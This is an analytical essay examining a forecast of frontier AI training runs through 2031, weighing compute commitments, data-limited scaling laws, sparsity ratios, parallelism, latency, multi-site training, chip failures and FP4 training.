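Anthropic has ordered enough compute, but the delivery dates are doubtful. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that the company's prospectus lists $900.9 billion of long-term purchase commitments and leases. Other outlets give lower totals because they count the contracts differently, and Anthropic does not disclose the capacity in gigawatts. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five deals with the largest stated amounts will cost an average of $103 billion a year once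 suppliers deliver. At the 2025 price, that would buy about 8 GW.

But about half of the $900.9 billion is due after 2030. InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude*, an investor page, describes one Anthropic agreement for up to 5 GW from Amazon, tied to ten years of spending, and another for about 3.5 GW of Google's TPU chips between 2027 and 2031. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* reports that Anthropic has also reserved $125 billion to $150 billion of capacity that becomes available only between 2028 and 2031. So Anthropic could well reach 10 GW at least a year after Nesov's date.

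The industry's investment is rising fast, though more slowly than the compute used in Nesov's training runs. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent $413 billion on capital projects in 2025, according to Quartz (2026). Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that the large cloud companies are expected to spend nearly $700 billion in 2026, some of it on leases and power contracts that will only yield compute later. Epoch AI projects more than $1 trillion for 2027. It calculates that spending growth of about 70% a year, combined with cheaper computing, expands the world's computing capacity 2x to 3x a year.

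Leading developers can grow faster than that only by taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20% at the end of 2025. In Epoch AI's illustration, if they quadruple their compute every year while the world triples its own, they will hold about 80% within five years. After that they can grow only as fast as the industry. Nesov's series already includes a similar slowdown, in which a company's power nearly triples in 2027 and then grows by 1.4x to 1.7x a year.

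Money is probably not the immediate obstacle, as Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's case, but some of the financing now depends on the chip supplier. Nvidia has guaranteed up to $105 billion for an Ohio campus where OpenAI plans to lease space, and its interim chief executive said in November that the company was "rigorously evaluating" future guarantees, according to Observer.

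### What a delay would do

If power and chips both arrive a year late throughout the series, each run takes place a year later, and Nesov's 22T model would move from 2029 to 2030. The delay reduces the compute available in a given year most when compute is growing fastest. A developer that had to train its 2029 model with the 2028 compute would have a quarter of the planned FLOPs, while one that trained its 2030 model with the 2029 compute would have four fifths.

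If the buildings were late but the chips were on time, a developer could make up part of the delay by filling the buildings with newer chips. With 3 GW of Rubin instead of 5 GW, a three-month run in 2029 would supply about 4.8e28 FLOPs, and extending the run to five months would bring the total back to 8e28. This works only if Nvidia delivers Rubin on time. Rubin has started well, with nearly $20 billion in sales in the quarter that ended in October 2026.

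Epoch AI thinks planned sites are more likely to finish late than early. Anthropic's prospectus lists late power connections and shortages of chips and equipment among its risks. According to the 2024 study, a new power plant waits an average of five years to connect to the US grid, and a new transmission line takes about ten. In June 2026 the federal energy regulator ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting datacenters and other large users, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*.

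Company announcements often omit such delays. In January 2026, Musk said that Colossus 2 had become the first gigawatt-scale training cluster and would reach 1.5 GW by April. Epoch AI put it at 946 MW in November and expects about 1.5 GW in 2027. Musk may have included power for cooling in his figures, but Epoch AI's estimate for January was only 280,000 H100-equivalents, about a quarter of what it projected for July.

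## How many active parameters a given amount of compute and data calls for

If fresh text were unlimited, the compute Nesov assigns to the largest run of 2029 would call for only about 7.5T active parameters, a third of the 22T he forecasts. The rest comes from an assumption about what developers will do when they run short of text.

### From compute to model size

Training N active parameters on D tokens takes C = 6ND FLOPs, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute has to train a larger model on less text. A larger model can represent more of the patterns in the text, but beyond some size there is too little text for the model to make use of its extra parameters.

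Researchers look for the best balance between model size and amount of training data by training several models of different sizes with the same number of FLOPs. They measure each model's loss, which is its error in predicting text that was not in the training data. The loss forms a U-shaped curve when plotted against model size, and the lowest point marks the compute-optimal model. The curve is nearly flat around that point, so missing the optimum by a modest factor raises the loss only slightly.

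At the lowest point D = rN, where r is the compute-optimal ratio. The cost formula then becomes C = 6rN², which gives the size formula introduced earlier and a matching one for tokens:

N = √(C / 6r)

D = √(C × r / 6)

A ratio twice as high calls for about 30% fewer parameters and 40% more tokens.

For the 2026 run, with 1.3e27 FLOPs and a ratio of 120, the formulas give Nesov's 1.3T active parameters and 160T tokens. For 2028 he uses 2e28 FLOPs and a ratio of 240:

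N = √(2e28 / 1,440) ≈ 3.7T, and D ≈ 900T tokens

Compute rises 15-fold between the two runs, but the number of active parameters less than triples. Nesov expects developers to move from 8x to 30x sparsity in those two years, which doubles the ratio of training tokens to active parameters. At the old ratio of 120, the 2028 compute would call for 5.3T active parameters.

### Where the ratio comes from

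The best-known value is 20 tokens per parameter, from a 2022 study by Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind. Researchers call it the Chinchilla paper, after a model that the team trained. It describes the loss of a dense model as a sum of three terms:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the error from having too few parameters, and the third is the error from having too little data. Researchers find the constants by fitting the formula to many small training runs. The best ratio of data to parameters is the same at every scale if α and β are equal; otherwise it rises or falls as compute grows.

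The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is a rule of thumb for small runs. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) find in *Predictable Scale* that it holds only between about 1e20 and 1e21 FLOPs. Nesov infers from Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 that the ratio is about 40 for dense models at 4e25 FLOPs. For that compute and ratio, the size formula gives almost exactly the 405B parameters of Meta's largest Llama 3 model.

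Nesov then multiplies 40 by three for a model with 8x sparsity and by six for one with 30x sparsity, which gives his 120 and 240. He read these multipliers off two plots that match those in *Parameters vs FLOPs* (Abnar, Shah and colleagues, 2025). The paper's text gives neither multiplier.

Abnar and colleagues, most of them at Apple, trained mixture-of-experts models at five compute budgets between 3e19 and 1e21 FLOPs. They varied the share of experts that stay inactive for each token from 0% to 98%. Ignoring the parameters that all tokens share, 8x sparsity corresponds to about 88% on this scale and 30x to about 97%. At every budget, sparser models reached a lower loss. The best sparse models had more total parameters but fewer active parameters than the best dense ones.

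The ratio of training tokens to active parameters rises with sparsity because a model with fewer active parameters uses less compute per token, so the same budget covers more tokens. At fixed compute, the ratio varies with the inverse square of the active count, so if it triples, the active count is lower than the best dense model's by a factor of 1.7. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) reports the same pattern from a separate set of training runs, also at five compute budgets.

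Nesov uses the same plots to estimate a threefold compute advantage for 8x sparsity and a sixfold one for 30x. Moving from 8x to 30x should therefore be equivalent to doubling compute. Combined with the 15-fold increase in FLOPs, this would give the 2028 model 30 times the effective compute of the 2026 model if there were enough data. Nesov guesses that the data shortage reduces this to about 20 times.

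The multipliers are uncertain. Nesov's 2026 run is more than a million times larger than the largest run in the Apple study by Abnar and colleagues. They also found that the best number of active parameters falls faster with sparsity as the budget grows, so the right ratio for a very large sparse model could be well above 240. Their formula explained 99% of the variance in the runs they fitted it to, but only 68% in the sparsest models, the 98%-sparse ones they had set aside as a test.

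A sparse model may also be less useful than its loss suggests. On most tests in the study, models with the same loss did equally well regardless of sparsity, but the sparser ones did worse on reading comprehension. Abnar and colleagues suspect that these models do too little arithmetic per token. In a separate experiment, they made existing Qwen models write longer solutions to school mathematics problems. The sparse model gained more accuracy per extra word than dense models with a similar number of active parameters, so written reasoning may reduce the gap.

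### What changes when text runs out

Nesov assumes that a developer has up to 200T unique tokens, perhaps half of them text. That is enough for his 2026 model, which needs 160T, but the 2028 run would need 900T, or 4.5 times the supply.

A developer short of data can repeat the data it has. It can also train a larger model, which uses the same compute on fewer tokens. Nesov splits the 4.5-fold shortfall equally between the two, as a factor of about 2.1 each. The developer makes 2.1 passes over the 200T tokens and trains a model 2.1 times as large as the formula gives. The 2028 model therefore has 7.9T active parameters instead of 3.7T, for the same 2e28 FLOPs.

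In general, the shortfall is the number of tokens the run calls for, √(Cr/6), divided by the number of unique tokens, U. Multiplying N by the square root of this shortfall gives

N = (C/6)^(3/4) / (r^(1/4) × U^(1/2))

When unique data is limited, model size grows with the 3/4 power of compute instead of the square root. Ten times the compute calls for 5.6 times the active parameters, compared with 3.2 times when data is unlimited. Size is also inversely proportional to the square root of unique data, so halving the data makes the model about 40% larger. Doubling the ratio makes the model 16% smaller, compared with 29% when data is unlimited.

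200T unique tokens become too few at 2e27 FLOPs for a model with 8x sparsity and at 1e27 FLOPs for one with 30x. Nesov's 2026 run is between these two amounts of compute, so on his assumptions the largest developers are reaching this data limit now.

The table inverts the formula to show the compute needed for a model of a given size. The figures follow from Nesov's ratio of 240, his 200T unique tokens and his equal split, but he does not publish them himself.

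| Active parameters | FLOPs with unlimited data | FLOPs with 200T unique tokens | Passes over the 200T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10T | 1.4e29 | 2.7e28 | 2.3 |
| 20T | 5.8e29 | 6.9e28 | 2.9 |
| 30T | 1.3e30 | 1.2e29 | 3.3 |

When data is scarce, a 10T model makes sense at a fifth of the compute it would otherwise take, and a 30T model at an eleventh. With unlimited data, the 2.2e29 FLOPs that Nesov expects for 2031 would call for a model with only 12T active parameters. His forecast of tens of trillions of active parameters by 2029 therefore depends on text being scarce.

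A model with more parameters is therefore not always better. The 22T model of 2029 would be three times as large as the 7.5T model that the same compute could train on unlimited text, but would have a higher loss.

### Experiments on repeated data

Nesov bases the equal split on a May 2026 paper that he says supports it only vaguely. The paper is probably *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, by Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), although another group published a scaling law for scarce data in the same month.

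Lovelace and colleagues at Cornell University trained hundreds of dense models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, making up to 16 passes over the same web text. Repeating text still lowered the loss but also caused overfitting, in which a model memorises its training text instead of learning general patterns. They added a penalty for overfitting to the Chinchilla law. The penalty is higher for larger models and smaller datasets, and each additional pass adds more to it than the one before. Beyond a certain amount of compute, the formula predicts the lowest loss for a larger model trained for fewer passes.

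An influential 2023 study by Muennighoff and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion, that developers short of data should train smaller models for more passes. Their formula treated each further pass over the data as worth a little less than the last, but never harmful. When Lovelace and colleagues refitted this formula to the 2023 runs, four passes were worth about 3.8 passes of fresh text.

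Lovelace and colleagues traced the disagreement to the constants. Muennighoff's team had taken its constants from the Chinchilla runs, but these explained only 71% of the variance in the team's own single-pass runs. Constants fitted to the team's single-pass runs explained 99%, and with them the older formula also gives larger models and fewer passes. This supports Nesov's view that developers short of data should train larger models.

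The equal split can be compared with configurations that Lovelace and colleagues chose with their formula and then trained. They used two strengths of weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero during training and so makes memorising harder. Each table entry gives the number of parameters and passes. In the third column, repeated text counts the same as fresh text. Two of that column's entries, for 250M tokens at 1e19 FLOPs and 500M at 3e19, are calculated from the published constants.

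| Unique tokens | FLOPs | Repeats count as fresh text | Equal split | Lovelace, standard weight decay | Lovelace, strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250M | 5e18 | 280M, 12 | 970M, 3.5 | 700M, 5 | 550M, 6 |
| 250M | 1e19 | 420M, 16 | 1.7B, 4 | 3B, 2 | 1B, 6 |
| 500M | 1e19 | 390M, 8 | 1.1B, 2.8 | 700M, 5 | 830M, 4 |
| 500M | 2e19 | 700M, 10 | 2.2B, 3.2 | 2.2B, 3 | not trained |
| 500M | 3e19 | 810M, 12 | 2.8B, 3.5 | 5B, 2 | 2.5B, 4 |

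With standard weight decay, the equal split gives too large a model in two of the five cases, too small a model in two, and the right size in one. Strong weight decay produced the better model in three of the four cases where the two were compared, using more passes and mostly smaller models. The equal split gives models 10% to 80% larger than those. If the same held for Nesov's 2029 run, the model would have roughly 13T to 20T active parameters instead of 22T.

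The formula may not hold at the scale of Nesov's 2029 model. The largest repeated-data runs it is based on had 500 million parameters and 800 million unique tokens. Nesov's model would have 44,000 times as many active parameters and 250,000 times as much unique data.

The published formulas for the penalty from repeating data give very different results when extended that far. Lovelace and colleagues offer a simple version with one constant and a fuller version with four, and both fit their small runs well. For a 22T model making three passes over 200T tokens, the simple version adds 0.005 to the loss. The fuller version adds 0.55 with standard weight decay and 0.0001 with strong weight decay. In the same fit, the whole error from having too few parameters is about 0.02 at that size. Repetition could therefore do almost no harm or wipe out the benefit of a larger model. Lovelace and colleagues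 caution that they cannot confirm their exponents at the scales leading developers use.

They trained only dense models, so their results also don't show whether overfitting depends on active or total parameters. The distinction matters a great deal for Nesov's 2029 model, which at 30x sparsity would have about 650T total parameters, or three for every unique token. If total parameters determine overfitting, developers would have good reason to use less sparsity. Nesov notes that high sparsity helps less when data is scarce, because sparse models need more tokens. Under his rule, returning to 8x sparsity in 2029 would raise the active count to about 26T and reduce the total to about 210T.

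*Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) presents the other data-limited law of May 2026. Under this law, a fixed dataset has a best model size, and larger models do worse even with unlimited compute. Bryant and Liu showed this on MNIST, a simple collection of handwritten digits, where the best model for 60,000 training images had around 250,000 parameters. They don't estimate the best size for a leading language model, but a best size would limit how far a developer could make up for missing text with more parameters.

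Research from October 2026 has not settled how many repeats are best. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) describes several studies in which the best number of repeats depends on model size. One of them found that larger models do best with slightly more repetition when tokens per parameter stay constant, whereas the Cornell penalty is higher for larger models. The paper attributes such differences partly to how each experiment sets its training budget.

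Developers may also have a better use for spare compute than training one very large model. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) covers ensembling, which means training several models and combining their predictions. This uses more compute on the same data without making any single model larger. If it works at the largest scales, a developer with 8e28 FLOPs and 200T tokens could reasonably train several models, each with well below 22T active parameters.

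### How much unique data there is

The 200T figure is Nesov's assumption, and the leading developers don't disclose how much data they have. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33T tokens, but that is only the amount one company with less compute chose to use.

Epoch AI's 2024 study of scaling to 2030 gives a much wider range, estimating that developers would have the equivalent of 400T to 20,000T training tokens by then, after allowing for data quality, repetition, images, audio and video. In Nesov's forecast, models from 2028 to 2031 are trained on two to four passes over 200T unique tokens, or roughly 400T to 800T in all, which is at the pessimistic end of that range. If the high end is right, no run in his forecast would be short of data.

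The next table applies his rule to the 8e28 FLOPs he expects for 2029, again at 240 tokens per parameter.

| Unique tokens | Active parameters | Passes |
|---|---|---|
| 100T | 32T | 4.2 |
| 200T | 22T | 3.0 |
| 400T | 16T | 2.1 |
| 1,000T | 10T | 1.3 |
| 1,800T or more | 7.5T | 1 |

Anything between 100T and 1,000T is plausible on the available evidence, and this alone changes the answer by a factor of three.

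Much of the uncertainty comes from images, audio and video. If they teach a model little that helps it predict text, the useful supply may be closer to the 100T tokens of text in Nesov's total, and his rule would give 32T active parameters. But a commenter on his forecast argued that leading companies may have far more data than outsiders think, since they could use multimodal data and the code they collect from users of their subsidised products. The commenter also cites research suggesting that a token of code reduces loss only about half as much as a token of ordinary language, so a large amount of code would add less than the same number of language tokens.

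Synthetic data, text that models write for training, would add to the supply only if it taught a new model something that the original text did not. Epoch AI speculated in 2024 that synthetic data could increase the supply substantially. If it does, the compute-optimal models of 2029 will be smaller than Nesov forecasts.

Filtering has the opposite effect. Lovelace and colleagues note that raw text is abundant, but developers discard much of it and repeat the best parts. According to Abnar and colleagues, DeepSeek found in 2024 that with better data, a larger share of compute should go into model size, which lowers the ratio of tokens to parameters. Strict filtering therefore leaves a developer with fewer unique tokens and reduces the number needed per parameter, and both are reasons to train a larger model.

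The amount of data also depends partly on what a company will pay for it. Bryant and Liu include the price of data in their calculation, and as data becomes more expensive relative to compute, the best plan shifts towards a smaller dataset and more passes over it. A company that spends tens of billions of dollars a year on compute could also spend heavily on new data, if enough is for sale.

### Whether the ratio rises with compute

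Nesov keeps the ratio at 240 for every model with 30x sparsity, from 2e28 FLOPs in 2028 to 2.2e29 in 2031. Li and colleagues dispute that the best ratio is constant. In their scaling law, Farseer, the benefit of more data depends on model size, and the best ratio rises steadily with compute.

The Farseer paper gives strong evidence that its scaling law predicts loss better than the Chinchilla law. It fits both laws to results from about 1,000 models, which took roughly 3 million H100 hours to train. It then uses each law to predict the loss of runs outside the fitted range, including a model with 25.1B parameters. Farseer's average error on these runs was 0.5%, compared with 2.7% for the Chinchilla law.

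Li and colleagues' evidence on the ratio itself is weaker. They point out that the rising ratio matches how companies trained recent models such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. But companies also exceed the optimal ratio to make their models cheaper to run, so the ratios they use don't show which one gives the lowest loss for the training compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* gives the example of Meta, which increased training compute between Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B without making the model larger.

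A commenter on Nesov's forecast recommended using Farseer. Nesov replied that he expects the ratio of tokens to parameters to stay fairly stable, that he takes it directly from experiments on model size, not from a formula for loss, and that his 240 is already far from Chinchilla's 20. The commenter answered that the Chinchilla law explains 99.17% of the variance in Farseer's data, but that its errors follow a pattern and are largest at both ends of the range. The commenter thinks this shows that a more complicated law is needed and that the best ratio rises with compute.

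The commenter is probably right that the Chinchilla law is too simple, but Farseer isn't necessarily the law that should replace it. Bryant and Liu fitted their own formula to Farseer's data and report that it predicts the distant runs more accurately than Farseer does. When data costs nothing, their formula gives Chinchilla's allocation.

Fits to small runs can differ even on whether the ratio of training tokens to parameters should rise or fall with scale. The constants that Lovelace and colleagues at Cornell fitted to their single-pass runs give a ratio that falls from about 14 tokens per parameter for a model with 100 million parameters to less than one for a model with 1.3 trillion. No leading developer trains on nearly so few tokens per parameter. The Cornell group used the same learning rate and batch size for every model, which may have distorted the trend.

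Nesov's ratios of tokens to parameters for dense models rise with compute, from 20 at about 1e21 FLOPs (Chinchilla) to 40 at 4e25 (Llama 3), if the two figures are comparable. If the ratio kept rising at the same pace, it would be about 390 for a sparse model in 2029. With 200T unique tokens, that would lower the forecast from 22T active parameters to about 20T. A ratio of 960, four times Nesov's for a sparse model, would lower it only to 16T, whereas five times as much unique data would lower it to 10T.

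## Whether a model this large can be trained: memory, networks and latency

With the compute and data Nesov expects for 2028, a developer would train a model with 7.9T active parameters and, at 30x sparsity, about 240T total parameters. The run would use more than a million chips for three months. Even if the chips had enough peak FLOPs in total, training would take much longer if they spent most of their time waiting for each other.

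### What the cluster has to store

Training takes more memory than serving because, for each weight, the software also stores a gradient, which is the correction computed from the latest text, and optimiser state. The optimiser state is usually two running averages that determine how far to move the weight, plus a 32-bit copy of the weight so that rounding doesn't erase small corrections. A 16-bit weight and a 16-bit gradient take 2 bytes each, and the two averages and the copy, all 32-bit, take 4 bytes each, for a total of 16 bytes per weight.

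At 16 bytes per parameter, a 240T model takes 3.8 petabytes (PB). By Nesov's power estimates, 3 GW can run about 15,000 to 19,500 GB200 racks, which hold roughly 200 to 270 PB of HBM. One copy of the model would use less than 2% of that memory. Nesov's 2029 model, with about 650T total parameters, would need about 10 PB, or 5% at most.

Training in FP4 would not reduce these totals much. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model trained partly in NVFP4. The developers used 4-bit inputs for the multiplications but kept the weights in 16 bits and the gradients, optimiser state and a more precise copy of the weights in 32 bits. Together these take 18 bytes per parameter.

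The cluster must also store activations, the intermediate results needed to compute the gradients. The memory they take up depends on how much text the model is processing at once. Software can discard activations and recompute them later, which takes extra arithmetic. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, assume that very large runs won't need to do this, because their clusters will have spare memory.

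Memory is a bigger problem on smaller clusters. In *Scaling Infrastructure to Support Multi-Trillion Parameter LLM Training*, Isaev, McDonald and Vuduc calculated in 2023 that a 100T model would need about a terabyte of slower memory attached to each GPU. At 16 bytes per parameter, that model needs 390 GB per GPU on 4,096 GPUs, a cluster size they modelled. In a 3 GW cluster, the 240T model needs about 3 GB of the 186 GB in each chip package.

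### Four ways to divide the work

In each training step, the model processes a batch of text, and the software averages the resulting gradients and updates the weights. Developers can divide a step among chips in four ways.

Data parallelism gives each copy of the model a different part of the batch. The copies must average their gradients before each update, so each receives about two numbers per parameter per step. This traffic depends on total rather than active parameters, so it is heavy for sparse models. The copies can split the optimiser state among them, with each updating its own portion of the weights and sending the results to the others.

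Tensor parallelism splits individual weight matrices between chips. Each chip computes only part of the result, so the chips must combine their parts after every one or two matrix multiplications. Developers keep this traffic on the fastest links, according to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*.

Pipeline parallelism puts different groups of layers, called stages, on different chips. It sends only one list of numbers per token from each stage to the next, but the later chips sit idle until the first results arrive. Developers reduce the waiting by splitting the batch into microbatches that follow each other through the pipeline. With p stages and m microbatches, the simplest schedule leaves chips idle for a fraction (p − 1)/(p − 1 + m) of the time. With 100 stages and 100 microbatches, that is about half the time. A newer schedule removes the idle time if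 there are about twice as many microbatches as stages.

Expert parallelism places the experts of an MoE model on different chips and sends each token to the chips that hold its chosen experts. *DeepSeek-V4* gives the bandwidth needed for these transfers to finish while the chips are computing. For V4-Pro, each gigabyte per second of bandwidth supports about 6.1 trillion FLOP/s. A Blackwell package running at its full FP8 speed would need about 810 GB per second, slightly less than the 900 GB per second available inside a rack. The 50 GB per second network card would support only 6% of full speed.

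Wider experts do more arithmetic for each byte they receive, so larger models can send more of this traffic outside the rack. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports 128-way expert parallelism on GB200 chips in the long-text phase of training, so its experts were spread across more than one 72-package rack.

Large training runs combine several methods of dividing the work. Falcon-180B, an older open model, was trained on 4,096 GPUs as 64 copies, each with 8 pipeline stages and every matrix split 8 ways. Combining methods reduces traffic because the traffic from each method depends on how many ways that method divides the work, while the number of chips is the product of all the divisions.

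### How batch size limits the number of chips

More copies and more microbatches require a larger batch, unless each chip gets less text at a time. A larger batch gives a more accurate gradient, but beyond the critical batch size, further accuracy hardly improves the model. In the approximation that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use, the improvement from one step is

ΔL = ΔL_max / (1 + b_noise / b)

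where b is the batch size and b_noise measures how much the gradient varies from one piece of text to another. When the two are equal, a step achieves half of the greatest possible improvement. Doubling the batch from there takes twice the arithmetic but raises the improvement only to two thirds.

If the critical batch size grows with the sixth root of training compute and the square root of sparsity, then for a run of 2e28 FLOPs it would be 27 million tokens for a dense model and nearly 150 million at 30x sparsity. The square-root relationship with sparsity is a guess. For comparison, Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model mostly with batches of 16 million tokens.

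The same method can be applied to Nesov's 2028 run. A GB200 rack needs to process about 600 tokens per expert at a time, or it spends longer reading weights from memory than multiplying. If the model has 100 layers and the batch has 150 million tokens, this minimum allows about 40 copies of the model, each spread over 380 to 490 racks.

To finish in three months, the cluster would have to process 53 million tokens a second, so a step would take about 2.7 seconds. Averaging 16-bit gradients between the copies over today's network cards would add 0.5 to 0.7 seconds to each step if the chips could do nothing else in the meantime, making the run up to about a quarter longer.

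A smaller useful batch would be a more serious problem. A batch of 27 million tokens would have enough text for only about seven copies of the model, each spread across more than 2,000 racks. Much more of the tensor and expert traffic would then go over the slow network.

### Where utilisation starts to fall

Erdil, a researcher at Epoch AI, and Schneider-Joseph built a simulator to find the largest training run that a cluster can complete efficiently in three months. For each amount of compute, it uses fixed rules to set the model's shape, the batch size and the amount of text, which is 20 tokens per parameter. It then searches for the fastest way to divide the work among the chips, given limits on memory bandwidth, network bandwidth and latency, the delay before a message or calculation starts. The simulation does not include chip failures.

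The table gives the compute at which utilisation falls below 80% of what a single chip can sustain. NVLink is Nvidia's fast connection inside a scale-up system.

| Hardware | Dense models | Sparse models |
|---|---|---|
| A100 servers | 3e28 FLOPs | 2e29 FLOPs |
| H100 servers | 2e28 | 7e28 |
| Hypothetical cluster with NVLink between all H100s | 4e29 | 7e29 |
| The same, with a tenth of the latency | 5e31 | 1e32 |

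The newer H100 does worse than the A100 because its arithmetic speed improved more than its connections did. On H100 servers, Nesov's 2028 run of 2e28 FLOPs would be within the limit for sparse models, and his 2029 run of 8e28 would be slightly over it.

Developers will use racks instead of eight-chip servers. The study does not simulate a 72-package rack, but it includes a shorter formula that treats each server as one large chip. For dense models on H100s, this formula gives 2e28 FLOPs. A GB200 rack has about 23 times the 16-bit arithmetic speed of an H100 server, 21 times the memory bandwidth and 9 times the bandwidth to the rest of the cluster. With the rack's values, the formula gives about 2e29 FLOPs, which is more than Nesov's runs for 2028 and 2029 and about equal to his run for 2031.

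Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect the formula to be accurate only to within one or two orders of magnitude. The limit it gives scales with the fourth power of bandwidth outside the rack, so network cards twice as fast would raise it 16-fold, to about the level where latency starts to reduce utilisation.

A run can also go past the limit. Once bandwidth is the bottleneck, utilisation is roughly inversely proportional to the cube root or fourth root of the number of GPUs. Ten times as many GPUs would therefore give about five times the useful compute, at twice the cost per FLOP.

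Latency sets a firmer limit. Each step must pass through the layers in order, forwards and backwards, however many chips share the work. Epoch AI expresses the largest trainable dense model as

N ≤ (training time × batch size) / (80 × layers × latency)

A three-month training run with 4 million tokens per batch, 120 layers and 9 microseconds of latency can reach at most about 400T parameters and 2e31 FLOPs. Nesov's largest run uses about a hundredth of that compute.

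The same comparison can be made for a single step. His 2028 run uses about 420T tokens, so with batches of only 4 million tokens it would need 105 million steps of 75 milliseconds each. At 9 microseconds per operation, passing through 120 layers takes at least 4.3 of those 75 milliseconds.

These estimates depend far more on the batch-size rule than on latency. When Epoch AI replaced the rule with one from Zhang and colleagues (2024), in which the critical batch size grows with roughly the square root of the number of training tokens, the training compute at which utilisation falls rose from 2e28 to 3e30 FLOPs. A rule from DeepSeek's early work, in which the batch size grows faster still, raised it to 3e33, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider rather optimistic.

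Training on less text also helps because it takes fewer steps. Epoch AI dismissed this as a waste of compute, but Nesov forecasts that developers will do it anyway because of the data shortage.

### Training across several sites

If developers split these runs between campuses, the copies of the model must exchange gradients over long distances. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that a US network of campuses could support runs of 2e28 to 2e30 FLOPs, if the connections between them were fast enough.

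If two campuses each train half the copies of a 240T model, each campus can first add up its own gradients, so only one set has to travel in each direction. At 16 bits per parameter, that set is 480 TB. Sending it within one 2.7-second step takes about 1,400 terabits per second. A pair of optical fibres can carry roughly 30 to 70 terabits per second, so the developer would need 20 to 47 pairs. Long-distance cables on land can hold hundreds of pairs.

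For a model with 30T total parameters, the gradients take 60 TB, and three to six fibre pairs would be enough to exchange them at the same pace. Both connections are technically possible, but a developer may not be able to get that many fibres between its sites at short notice. The exchange would also double the length of each step unless it overlaps with other work, and avoiding this slowdown would take more fibre or larger batches.

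Google has tested a method that needs much less bandwidth. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) divides the cluster into "learners", groups of chips that each train their own copy of the model. The learners send parts of their weights to a central program instead of averaging gradients at every step. The program combines the weights and returns the result while training continues. In the experiments, the learners exchanged one of the model's 24 fragments at each step. If each campus were one learner, the 240T model would need about 60 terabits per second in each direction, which one or two fibre pairs could carry.

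The results are good, but the models were small. A 5-billion-parameter dense model trained on 1T tokens with eight learners scored 69.8 on average across text tests, compared with 70.1 for ordinary training. The largest MoE model had 3.8 billion active parameters, about 1/2,000 as many as Nesov's 2028 model.

The method also worked on a mix of two generations of Google's TPUs, in which the slowest learners ran 18% behind the fastest. OpenAI could use a similar method to add its Blackwell chips in Abilene to a run on Rubin chips elsewhere.

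### Hardware failures

In ordinary training, all the chips wait for each other at every step, so a single failure can stop the whole run. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (2026), on training with the Aurora supercomputer, describes software that keeps spare machines ready and automatically restarts the run when a machine fails. The software also looks for machines that keep running but produce invalid numbers, which can ruin the saved copies of the model. Arcee, which trained its Trinity Large model on 2,048 new B300 GPUs, expected more failures than usual and built its software to recover quickly, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026).

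A 3 GW Blackwell cluster has 1.1 to 1.4 million chip packages. Douillard and colleagues simulated clusters of that size, assuming that each chip fails once a year on average, a rate they call aggressive. With 1.2 million chips, one would fail about every 26 seconds. The table gives their estimates of goodput, the share of the cluster's time spent on useful work. After a failure, "elastic" training pauses to reorganise and can then continue on fewer chips.

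| Chips | Ordinary training | Elastic training | 8 learners | 16 learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 72% | 88% | 98% | 99% |
| 600,000 | 38% | 69% | 94% | 96% |
| 1.2 million | 27% | 58% | 88% | 93% |
| 2.4 million | 18% | 40% | 80% | 86% |

Nesov's 40% utilisation would have to include these losses. If it covered only the time when chips were working, a three-month run on 1.2 million chips would take more than five months with elastic training, or about three and a half with eight learners. The real failure rate may be lower, and the team ran its actual experiments on only thousands of chips. But the simulation suggests that developers can't expect the same efficiency if they just make today's clusters ten times larger.

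### Low-precision training and stability

DeepSeek used FP8, the format Nesov assumes, for V4's main training and FP4 only afterwards. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) reports NVIDIA's test of FP4 pretraining on a 12-billion-parameter model, in which a small gap opened between FP4 and FP8 late in training. Better evidence for FP4 pretraining than this test is now available.

NVIDIA has since trained the 550B Nemotron 3 Ultra on 20T tokens in NVFP4, which it calls the largest successful demonstration of the format it knows of. To measure the effect on quality, its researchers switched to 16-bit training at three points in the run and continued for 74 billion tokens each time. The 4-bit run's loss was less than 0.4% higher on average. They kept the last 16 layers and several other sensitive parts in higher precision throughout.

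The run used about 6.6e24 FLOPs, so Nesov's 2028 run would be 3,000 times larger. FP4 may not save much time either. *Dory1.0-4B* reports a speed-up of only about 20% over 16-bit training, although Blackwell's rated FP4 speed is at least four times its 16-bit speed. The gain could be larger for big models, because matrix multiplication takes up a larger share of their training time.

Reducing the precision of gradients is riskier. To cut network traffic, NVIDIA added up the gradients of Nemotron's output layer in 16 bits instead of 32. After about 8T tokens, the model's loss began to rise because the 16-bit format had rounded away small contributions from part of the model. Training recovered when NVIDIA returned to an earlier checkpoint and restored 32-bit addition. The gradient traffic calculated above is for 16-bit values and would double with 32-bit values.

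Training became unstable again at about 16T tokens, and this time switching everything to 16 bits did not help. The researchers returned to the 15T-token point, began lowering the learning rate early and cut the planned length of the run to 20T tokens. They never found the cause. One warning sign was that the busiest expert in the first MoE layer was receiving about 12 times an even share of tokens, up from about 5 times at the start. An overloaded expert also slows training, because other chips have to wait for it.

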